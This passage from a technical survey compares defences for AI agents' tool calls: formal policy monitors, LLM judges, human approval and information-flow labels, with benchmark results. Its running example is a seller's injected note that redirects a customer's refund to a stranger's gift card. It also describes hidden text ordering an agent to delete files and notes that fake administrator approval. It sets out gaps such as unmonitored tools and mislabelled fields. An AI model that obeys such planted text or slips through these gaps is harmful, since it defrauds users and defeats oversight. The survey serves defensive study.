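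Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls on τ²-Bench from 983 to 719. Recoveries, in which the agent met the missing requirement and then completed the action, rose from 34 to 48 (from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions). Compared with a bare refusal, feedback raised task success for four of the five models, though the overall gain of two percentage points could be due to chance.

The recovery rate is low partly because many denied calls should never succeed. Of 1,613 policy denials, 191 were for actions the agent had already completed and 153 were for actions the policy rules out. Another 298 calls needed an earlier step, such as signing the customer in, and 185 needed the customer's approval. In 534 cases, the agent had to use a different tool, mostly because it had tried to operate the customer's own phone.

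The remaining 252 denials came from wrong argument values. For these, Lean can search for a correction by trying up to 32 small edits to the call. It returns the first edit that it can prove is of a kind the developer accepts as preserving the user's intent and results in a call the policy allows. In Ana's case, it could replace `gift_card_9025` with `credit_card_4417`, provided she had confirmed a refund to her credit card. The corrected call would still go through the normal check.

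The search repaired 88 of the 252 calls, in a median of two milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the repair directed the refund to the original payment method, which is what Ana needs. But Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded conversations, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same correction by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were sensible, though agents that can correct their own mistakes are also more likely to succeed for other reasons.

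*MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar system that gives its advice while the agent is running. When it blocks a call, it names a step the agent must take first or supplies corrected arguments. It can also prevent the model from generating the tokens of an unsafe call and make those of a useful call more likely.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

LEANGUARD's proof supports the claim that the agent cannot make any change the policy denies, but this claim depends on three assumptions that Lean can't check.

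The adapter must report the shop's data faithfully. If a bug made it read the payment method from the "refund account" field, which the seller can edit, R3 would accept the stranger's card, and the only remaining protection would be Ana noticing the wrong card on the confirmation screen. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for any rule that depends on history. Records of consent must be reliable too. In LEANGUARD's experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. One recorded approval didn't preserve the customer's spending limit.

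Every call that could break a rule must also pass through the monitor. If the agent has a shell tool that can reach the payment service, and the shop forgets to route that tool through LEANGUARD, the refund rules won't apply to refunds made with it.

Finally, the policy itself must be correct, and mistakes can be hard to spot. Kamath and colleagues call their version of τ-bench's refund rule a faithful translation, but as printed it accepts any destination whose name contains "gift_card", including cards that don't belong to the customer. This does little damage in τ-bench, where the refund tool rejects cards that aren't in the customer's profile. Ana's marketplace has no such check, so the rule would accept `gift_card_9025`, and the solver would correctly report that the fraudulent refund complies with the policy.

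Even if all three assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only what the agent must not do. Tiffany and colleagues note that Sapien can block a forbidden call but can't make the agent finish its task. If the seller's note persuades the model to tell Ana that her order isn't eligible for a refund, there is no forbidden call to block, and the seller keeps her $80.

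## Judging a tool call with a language model or a person

An agent should do only what the user asked for, but that rule is hard to turn into code. Ana asked for a refund on order 1001. Her request probably covers emailing her a receipt and certainly doesn't cover cancelling her other orders, but no field in the shop's database records the difference. A person can decide directly from Ana's words whether a proposed tool call should run, and so can a judge, which is a language model asked that question.

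### Rules about what people said

Written policies contain many rules that depend on a conversation. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy of τ²-Bench into 43 requirements and finds 29 that a guard cannot check from the call's arguments alone. Some need the result of an earlier lookup, which a rule on the agent's history can check. Others depend on what people said, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. Code could search the conversation for set phrases, but someone would have to list every phrase a customer might use to agree.

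Kang and colleagues also calculate what a guard loses by ignoring the conversation. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A guard that receives only A must give identical calls the same score. If we measure its error as the squared difference between that score and the truth (1 for a compliant call, 0 otherwise), the lowest average error it can reach is

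E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term remains even for a guard with the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose the agent proposes the same $80 refund to Ana's credit card in two equally common conversations, one where she has agreed and one where she hasn't. Then p is 1 when she has agreed and 0 when she hasn't, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25, the same error the guard would get by answering 0.5 every time.

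This argument favours any guard that uses the history, not just judges. LEANGUARD's single-use confirmations also distinguish the two conversations, because the harness records Ana's agreement as a fact. A judge is most useful where nobody has built such a record.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a judge as a service, currently in preview. As Google Cloud describes it, a gateway intercepts each model response that contains a tool call and sends it to a policy engine. There a language model receives the user's current prompt, the chat history, the list of available tools, the company's rules and the proposed call. It makes two checks:

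- **User intent.** The call must match what the user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the model proposes `send_email`, the judge denies the call.
- **Company rules.** The call must comply with rules that administrators write in plain English. Under a rule against automatic refunds above $75, the judge denies a refund for an $89 order.

A call has to pass both checks. The judge returns ALLOW or DENY with a written rationale. If it denies the call, the call doesn't run and the agent receives a message instead. The intent check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules.

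Unlike NOMOS, Google's engine leaves the rules in English and has the judge interpret them for every call. A compliance officer can therefore change a rule without a developer, but nobody can prove in advance what the rule will block.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's main example, a finance team's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to addresses at the company until the earnings release. The agent proposes three calls:

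1. An email with the results to the company's controller passes.
2. An email to an outside investor, copied to a personal Gmail address, breaks the rule, so the judge denies it.
3. A planning document contains hidden text that tells the agent to delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder. The judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no rule allows it.

Ordinary code could compare the email addresses in the first two calls. Recognizing that a message contains unreleased results is harder, but a judge can do it. The third call shows why the intent check is useful. An allowlist would have let the deletion through, because the agent is supposed to have that tool.

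### Google's caveats

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It recommends starting in dry run mode, where the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. The judge bases its verdicts only on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so the finance team has to put the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions.

The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed model call produces either an error or no verdict. A request also gets no verdict if its web path is missing from the gateway's configuration. A shop that streams replies to its customers would have to turn streaming off for the engine to evaluate them, and should check the logs to confirm that it is evaluating calls.

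Google Cloud advises writing rules with exact limits and the tools' own terms. Its example of a bad rule is "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours." The tool has no parameter called "money back", and the rule defines neither anger nor business hours.

In one of Google's examples of correct behaviour, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents the approval. This is a little worrying because the only evidence is the user's own statement, and a dishonest customer could try the same approach to get a refund.

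### The intent check and Ana's refund

Google's check on user intent, like MAS-Guard's, may not stop the seller, because Ana did ask for a refund. In Google's sample log entry, the rationale for a refund call is that it matches the user's request to process a refund and meets a rule on the length of the order number.

The marketplace could add a rule that `issue_refund` may send money only to the payment method on the order. This would prompt the judge to compare the two card numbers, if the order record is in the chat history. But the sample verdict used 1,859 tokens, and the shop's AgentSpec rule already makes this comparison in code. The shop would do better to use the judge only for questions of meaning, such as whether the customer wants a refund or is only asking how refunds work.

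### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard, the predecessor of PolicyGuide, has a second language model, the verifier, check each proposed call that would change something:

1. The verifier receives the call, the full written policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far.
2. It marks each item on the checklist as met or not met.
3. It passes or blocks the call. The policy takes priority over the checklist, so one unmet item doesn't automatically block the call.
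4. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing and what to do next.

A language model writes the checklists in advance. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. Of the 43 requirements, the checklists stated 34 exactly and eight partly, and omitted one. They also set the free allowance for some passengers at three bags, where the policy allows four. Keeping the original policy in the prompt may help the verifier detect such mistakes.

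The main test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench, with the same model as agent and verifier. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. ToolGuard is an earlier system whose checks are Python code, generated in advance, with no access to the conversation.

| Model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
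| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The improvement comes mainly from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, all three models handled all 24 correctly in all four attempts. On tasks that required a change, the difference between PolicyGuard and no guard could be due to chance. ToolGuard often did worse than no guard because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

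Two further tests help explain the result. When GPT-5.4 had to review its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 50% of tasks, so a separate verifier seems to add more than a second look. In a version without checklists, Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from the verifier's prompt. The verifier then had no evidence that any customer had agreed to anything, and the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. When the verifier had the dialogue, the agent succeeded in 26% of attempts at these tasks.

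The median check with GPT-5.4 took about eight seconds. Checking lengthened the average task from 32 seconds to 45 and added roughly one cent to its cost. A smaller verifier, GPT-5.4-mini, removed nearly all of the delay but cut the success rate from 58% to 52%. A shop may gain less than an airline, because PolicyGuard barely changed the score on retail tasks.

### Wrong passes and wrong blocks

PolicyGuard's verifier passed two invalid calls on the tasks that required refusal. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card could cover a $192 fare difference, and in the other, that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so neither did any harm, but Ana's marketplace has no such check on refund destinations.

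The verifier also blocked calls it should have allowed. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." With Gemini as the verifier, PolicyGuard blocked the change because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent succeeded in one of four attempts at that task with the guard and in all four without it. The error is awkward because judges are supposed to handle paraphrase better than code does, but Kang and colleagues don't report that it was common.

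A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested several models that receive a list of rules along with the content to check. DynaGuard-8B, a fast guard trained to apply whatever rules it receives, scored 81.65% with the rules in their original order and 74.23% on average with the same rules shuffled. The tests covered content moderation, not tool calls, but a judge of tool calls has a similar task.

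A second test took content that broke a rule and removed only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict accordingly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard-8B had apparently learned what bad content usually looks like and was partly ignoring the list of rules. If a shop's guard does the same, it may keep enforcing an outdated rule after the rule is deleted.

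Written reasoning helps but takes time. Li, Zhao and Xiao's guard, also called LPG, compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps that it never writes out, then gives a verdict and the number of any broken rule. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main benchmarks and ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. A team can run their tests on any judge by replaying recorded calls with the rules reordered, or with one rule missing, and counting how many verdicts change without good reason.

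### Injected text in the judge's prompt

A judge needs context to decide well, but some of that context may come from the attacker. If the judge receives the whole conversation, it also receives the seller's note, which could mislead it just as it could mislead the agent, especially if the judge and the agent are the same model.

Kang and colleagues tested this with a note, added to two of the airline's tool results, claiming that an administrator had already approved the customer's changes. In 96 attempts at tasks that called for refusal, 11 calls that would change something got through without a guard and two with PolicyGuard. In one of those two cases, the verifier explicitly rejected the note. In the other, its reasoning didn't mention the note and contained an unrelated error. This is encouraging, but the test used one fixed set of notes and no attacker who adapted to the verifier.

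PolicyGuard, like PolicyGuide, instructs its verifier to trust tool results over the user's claims. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction doesn't distinguish a database field from free text inside the same result. The verifier would therefore treat both Ana's credit card and the seller's claim about the gift card as confirmed by a tool.

Another approach is to keep outside text away from the judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic isolates the classifier so that malicious text in files and web pages can't mislead it.

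A judge isolated from the order record can't tell which card Ana used, because her message doesn't mention it. The harness could instead give the judge the price and payment method from the database and leave out the note. OpenAI similarly advises giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. Someone still has to decide which fields are safe to include.

### Feedback that revises the plan

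A plain denial would protect Ana's $80 but leave her without a refund. Many judges offer no better option. Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, released in 2025, includes an alignment check that uses a language model to audit the agent's reasoning for signs of departure from the user's goal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, class LlamaFirewall with systems that intervene by allowing or blocking. In their tests, several existing guards detected an average of 58.6% of prompt injections. Even when a guard detected the attack, the agent went on to complete the user's task in fewer than 2.4% of cases.

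Their own guard, Tri-Guard, gives one of three verdicts before each tool call:

- **Proceed** runs the call.
- **Update** returns written feedback, and the agent revises its plan. Tri-Guard then checks the new plan, up to a set number of attempts.
- **Refuse** ends the task without running the tool, for requests that are harmful in themselves.

In Ana's case, an update might tell the agent to ignore the note and refund the original payment method. PolicyGuard's messages do a similar job, but Tri-Guard is a small model (9 billion parameters) that Sun and colleagues trained for this purpose on feedback from GPT-5.4.

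They compared it with TS-Guard, an earlier guard that turns a safety rating into a verdict of safe or unsafe, by putting each in the same agent loop. These are the results for injections through tool results on Agent Security Bench:

| Agent model | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, TS-Guard | Attack success, Tri-Guard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, TS-Guard | Tasks completed, Tri-Guard |
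|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% | 4.4% | 7.7% | 57.7% | 30.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 36.4% | 13.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 3.5% | 11.4% | 70.4% | 52.3% | 72.8% |

Tri-Guard let through somewhat more attacks than TS-Guard, but agents using it completed far more of their users' tasks. That seems a good tradeoff for most customer service work, though less clearly so with GPT-5.1, where Tri-Guard let through about three times as many attacks as TS-Guard.

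The seller's attack may also be harder for Tri-Guard than these injections were. Sun and colleagues labelled their training examples partly by which tools the agent had called, since those showed whether it was doing the user's task or the attacker's. The choice of tool doesn't distinguish Ana's refund from the fraudulent one, because both use the same tool.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Sometimes the user has information that the judge needs to decide. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard that can execute a call, refuse it or ask the user. The guard is meant to ask when an action is acceptable but its purpose or target is unclear. A refund to a card that Ana has never mentioned would qualify, and she could confirm or reject the card in one reply.

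The guard produces a probability for each option: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refusal is at least as likely as each of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the call only if q reaches a threshold τ that the developer sets. Suppose the guard gives Ana's refund probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then q is about 0.67. A shop with τ at 0.5 would pay at once, while a more cautious shop with τ at 0.8 would ask her first. Changing τ requires no retraining and never overrides a refusal.

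The threshold trades one kind of error, asking needlessly, for another, acting when the guard should have asked. Models without special training tended to make one of these errors much more often than the other. DeepSeek-V3 asked in only 3.7% of cases where it should have acted, but went ahead in over 57% of cases where it should have asked. The strongest general models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right option about 70% to 73% of the time.

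Chen and colleagues report that Safety Sentry beats all these models and keeps both kinds of error low. But the comparison favours it, because it was trained on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test and the others were not. Whether an agent should act or ask first also depends partly on the user's preferences. Some of the imaginary users had cautious profiles and others permissive ones, so the correct answer for the same action could differ. A shop would want to check the guard against its own customers' preferences before relying on it.

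### Pausing a run for approval

A developer can also require a person's approval for a tool, whatever a judge would decide. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, this takes one setting on the tool, `needsApproval: true` in JavaScript or `needs_approval=True` in Python. When the model calls `issue_refund`, the process is as follows:

1. The SDK records an interruption and doesn't run the tool.
2. The run returns a list of interruptions and a saved state.
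3. The application shows the request to somebody, who approves or rejects it.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

The application can store the state and resume hours later, so a refund can wait overnight for a staff member. The pause also works if the tool belongs to a specialist agent further along the workflow.

This safeguard can easily become a formality. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of the tool awaiting approval and then approves the call automatically, which is fine for demonstrating the mechanism. But if a developer added an approve button and changed nothing else, the reviewer would see only "issue_refund", without the amount or destination, and couldn't notice the stranger's card.

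### How carefully people review

People who get many similar requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and gives it as a reason for building the classifier. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests are probably safe.

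A test with commands known to be dangerous provides better evidence. Hyrax, a blog that summarizes Anthropic's study, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed steady.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and a shell command is harder to understand than a refund, so a shop's staff might do better than these testers. The decline over a session is still a serious warning for anyone planning to have a clerk approve hundreds of refunds a day. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That may be right, but people may also reject plans because they want something different.

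OpenAI describes similar behaviour among users of Codex, its coding agent. A sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything a program can do. In OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, a separate agent assesses requests to act outside the sandbox. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

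People are still needed when a classifier judges tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment, and that it may block harmless ones. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. This division of work seems sensible because a person who gets few requests has more reason to read each one.

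For the marketplace, ordinary code could issue refunds to the original payment method once the customer has agreed, and send only the other refunds to a person. Ana's fraudulent refund would then be one of a handful that a person reviews that day. The approval screen should show the order's payment method next to the proposed destination, so the clerk doesn't have to look anything up.

The shop could also ask Ana, who knows that the gift card isn't hers. But the harness must write the question from the call's actual arguments, as it does with LEANGUARD. If the model writes the question, the seller's note could influence the wording, and Ana might agree to "your $80 refund" without learning where the money is going.

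## Tracking where an argument's value came from

The marketplace can block the stranger's gift card by checking it against the correct value in its database, the payment method on Ana's order. For many other arguments, the correct value isn't known in advance. An agent may have to email an address it found in a message or pay an account named in a bill. Information flow control instead checks where the value came from. Each piece of data carries a label for its source, anything computed from that data inherits the label, and the harness refuses a call if a sensitive argument has an untrusted label.

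### Labels and how they spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the idea formally. In the simplest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the agent computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted. A policy states which label the decision to call a tool must have, and which label each argument must have. The marketplace could require T for both the decision to call `issue_refund` and its destination:

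| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Ana's order page | T |
| 80 | The shop's price record | T |
| `credit_card_4417` | The shop's payment record | T |
| `gift_card_9025` | The seller's note | U |

The gift card number is not allowed in the destination field, however plausible the call looks. The seller can't get around this by changing the wording, or by putting a bare number in the "refund account" field, as long as the shop labels that field untrusted (U) too. If the shop instead labelled the whole order record trusted (T) because it came from the shop's own database, the fraud would succeed.

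Labels can also list who may read a piece of data. Suppose Ana and the shop's staff may read her address, and the staff and the seller may read a delivery message. Only the staff may then read a text that combines the two, so the harness would refuse to email that text to the seller.

The language model makes this difficult because, once it has read the order, including the note, nobody can tell which words influenced its next call. The safe choice is to label everything it writes afterwards U, but then the harness also blocks the refund to Ana's own card. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

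### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning) avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo, developed it with another group of researchers in 2025. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, describes its parts, which would handle Ana's refund like this:

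1. **The planner**, a language model, receives only Ana's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python.
2. **The interpreter**, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. **The quarantined model** extracts values from untrusted text when the plan needs them. It has no access to tools, and its answers go into tagged variables.
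4. **A policy** receives each proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The plan might be as short as this:

```
order = get_order(order_id=1001)
issue_refund(order_id=1001,
             amount=order.price,
             destination=order.payment_method)
```

The planner never reads the seller's note, so the note can't add a step or replace the destination. If the shop kept payment details in free text and the plan had the quarantined model find Ana's card there, the note could mislead that model into returning `gift_card_9025`. The plan would stay the same, but the destination variable would hold the wrong card. The variable's tag would still list the seller's text as a source, so the policy could deny the refund.

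The price of this separation is that the planner can't change its plan in light of what the tools return. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also ran AgentDojo's standard attacks on three of its suites. Its results for CaMeL appear to be as follows:

| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Benign success, no defence | Benign success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
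| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

The newly generated attacks did no better against CaMeL than the standard ones. But CaMeL severely reduces task completion. This is harder to justify with GPT-5.4-mini, where benign success fell by about 25 points to eliminate attacks that had succeeded only 7% of the time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites earlier AgentDojo evaluations in which the loss was fairly modest, and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The smaller loss with GPT-5.4-mini is consistent with that expectation, although all three models tested here are small.

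A less strict defence may suit some shops better. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which also generated its own attack cases, CaMeL cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o mini from 45% to 5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 70% to 32.5%. With PromptArmor, which tries to delete only the injected instruction, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of tasks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an agent that answers questions about orders, but it lets through too many attacks for one that sends money.

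### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less from the planner. When `get_order` returns, the harness compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. The price and payment method are trusted, so the model can read them. The note is untrusted, so the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The conversation keeps its T label, and the refund to Ana's card can go ahead.

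If the agent needs the note, it can ask a quarantined model a question about it, and the answer goes into another untrusted variable. Or it can inspect the note's variable directly, which changes the conversation's label to U and restricts later calls.

These are the benign success rates on AgentDojo:

| Suite | No checks, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | No checks, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
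| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

In the security test, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the agent with no checks and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection. With the policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded even though the text was hidden, because the model sometimes inspected a variable and followed the instructions in it.

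The zero warrants some caution because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled trusted, which is the mistake an organization is most likely to make in practice.

### RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single model that reads everything. A "screener" estimates which parts of the history each tool call needs, and the system masks the rest before the model continues. Only the labels of the remaining text pass to the call. If those labels break the policy, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

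In Ana's case, the screener should keep the price and payment method and mask the note. The model no longer has the masked text, so a mistake by the screener should mostly cause inconvenience. The task may fail if the screener masks something necessary, and Ana gets a needless question if it keeps something unnecessary.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reasons about which text matters, and the other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each piece of input affects the output. In a preliminary study of agents running GPT-4o and Claude, a small open model's attention scores separated relevant from irrelevant text fairly well, but not cleanly. For Claude, 44% of the score distribution for relevant text fell in the low range where most irrelevant text lay.

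On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies, and task success under attack fell by less than 2%. Task success fell far more with CaMeL and FIDES, but the figures aren't directly comparable because RTBAS can prompt a user to confirm a suspicious call, while the other two were tested without that option.

### PRUDENTIA

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and is probably the most convincing successor from 2026. In the earlier systems, the planner isn't given the policies and may break one unnecessarily, for example by inspecting a variable it could have passed along unread. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies that apply. Before inspecting untrusted data, the planner is supposed to state why it must and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

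Kolluri and colleagues also changed the comparison. Many real agents need a person's approval for every consequential action, so a fair test of labels should count the approvals they save. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with no approvals, and the total number of approvals in completed tasks when the agent could ask for as many as it needed:

| Model | Completed without approvals, FIDES | Completed without approvals, PRUDENTIA | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, PRUDENTIA |
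|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

An ordinary agent running GPT-5 completed 72.3% of tasks but needed 52 approvals. PRUDENTIA matched that rate with no approvals, so the loss of completed tasks nearly disappears with a strong enough model. GPT-4o did worse with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES, apparently because it couldn't handle the extra planning. The approval counts leave out failed tasks, which favours agents that fail often.

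Kolluri and colleagues measured only ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. The attack success rate of zero there is based on their assumption that a person would stop any malicious call that needed approval. They ran attacks on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, with four models from GPT-4o to o4-mini. The attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases and never diverted PRUDENTIA. However, the user's tasks on WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text.

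PRUDENTIA also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent with labels.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system that has been tested against a wider range of attacks. The system records where values came from and checks that the user's request authorizes each effect of a call. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, and its success rate on benign tasks fell by at most three points. But the formal guarantee covers a stricter version than the one tested, because the tested version can restore a call that the provenance check has blocked. Most of the security gain came from the authorization check, so the results are only weak evidence for tracking sources.

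### Paying an invoice

Suppose the marketplace has its agent pay a supplier whose account number appears only in the invoice the supplier emailed. The agent has to take the number from untrusted data, so a policy that requires account numbers to come from a trusted source would refuse every such payment, including legitimate ones.

FIDES avoided this problem in the AgentDojo tests by relaxing the policy. Its rule for `send_money` required the decision to pay to be trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. An agent could therefore pay a hidden invoice without approval, using the account number in it, but it would pay a forged invoice the same way. PRUDENTIA's tests used the same policies. If Ana's shop copied this rule for `issue_refund`, the harness would accept the stranger's card whenever the agent filled the destination from a hidden variable.

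*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much the policy matters against attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Ordinary policies reduced the rate only to 23.1%. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks whether untrusted data influenced which steps ran, reduced it to zero. Complete policies are much harder to write for real settings than for a test, according to the paper.

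RTBAS would require the user to approve the payment. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent buying the ingredients in an online recipe, where untrusted text has to determine the purchase. One extra approval per invoice is little work, but it is useful only if the user knows the supplier's real account number.

*Environment Steering* (2026) takes a narrower approach. One of its rules requires a transfer's recipient account number to appear in a bill the agent fetched, and forbids a number that an injection planted in that page. An account number from a product review would fail the first condition. The second is much harder to check, because tracing a number to a bill doesn't establish that the bill is genuine. A shop would do better to compare the number with the supplier's account on file and have a person approve any change.

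### Choosing a tool on the strength of untrusted text

Some tasks also require untrusted text to determine which tool the agent uses. For example, an employee may tell the agent to read a customer's email and arrange a refund or an exchange, whichever the customer wants. Costa and colleagues found that about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. This explains much of FIDES's loss in banking and Slack.

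CaMeL's planner can't read the email and then decide. It could write both branches in advance, but strict mode would mark the chosen branch as influenced by the email, and a policy might then block the refund.

FIDES is designed to be more flexible. The quarantined model can return a single yes or no to the question "Does the customer want a refund?", and FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but limited to one bit. A policy can accept such an answer where it would reject free text. An attacker who controls the email could still trigger an unwanted refund, but couldn't supply a gift card number through that answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, so their results don't show how well it works.

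PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it T. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls separately, but a user who skims it and misses an injected eleventh item endorses that item too.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent read untrusted text and still call tools, but the labels limit which calls it may make. The main agent's label doesn't change. In CaMeL, by contrast, the model that reads untrusted text can't call any tools.

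Tracking how data influences an agent's choices is harder than tracking copied values. FIDES's formal guarantee of confidentiality covers data that passes directly into a call, but someone who can observe the sequence of calls may still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that ordinary tracking tools also lose the link to a source text when a model paraphrases it. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, is designed to recover such links, but it audits runs afterwards, so it can't block an action such as a payment.

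### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

Labels only become more restrictive as data combines, so in a long conversation nearly everything can end up labeled untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. If the agent inspects the seller's note early in a conversation, every later refund in that conversation needs approval, even for other orders.

CaMeL and FIDES slow the spread of labels by keeping untrusted text in variables, and RTBAS does so by masking what the next call doesn't need. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into a call and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the next best method. It missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. No attack call got past the policy in that test, but a missed flow can leave a call with an overly permissive label, which a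 masking error can't do.

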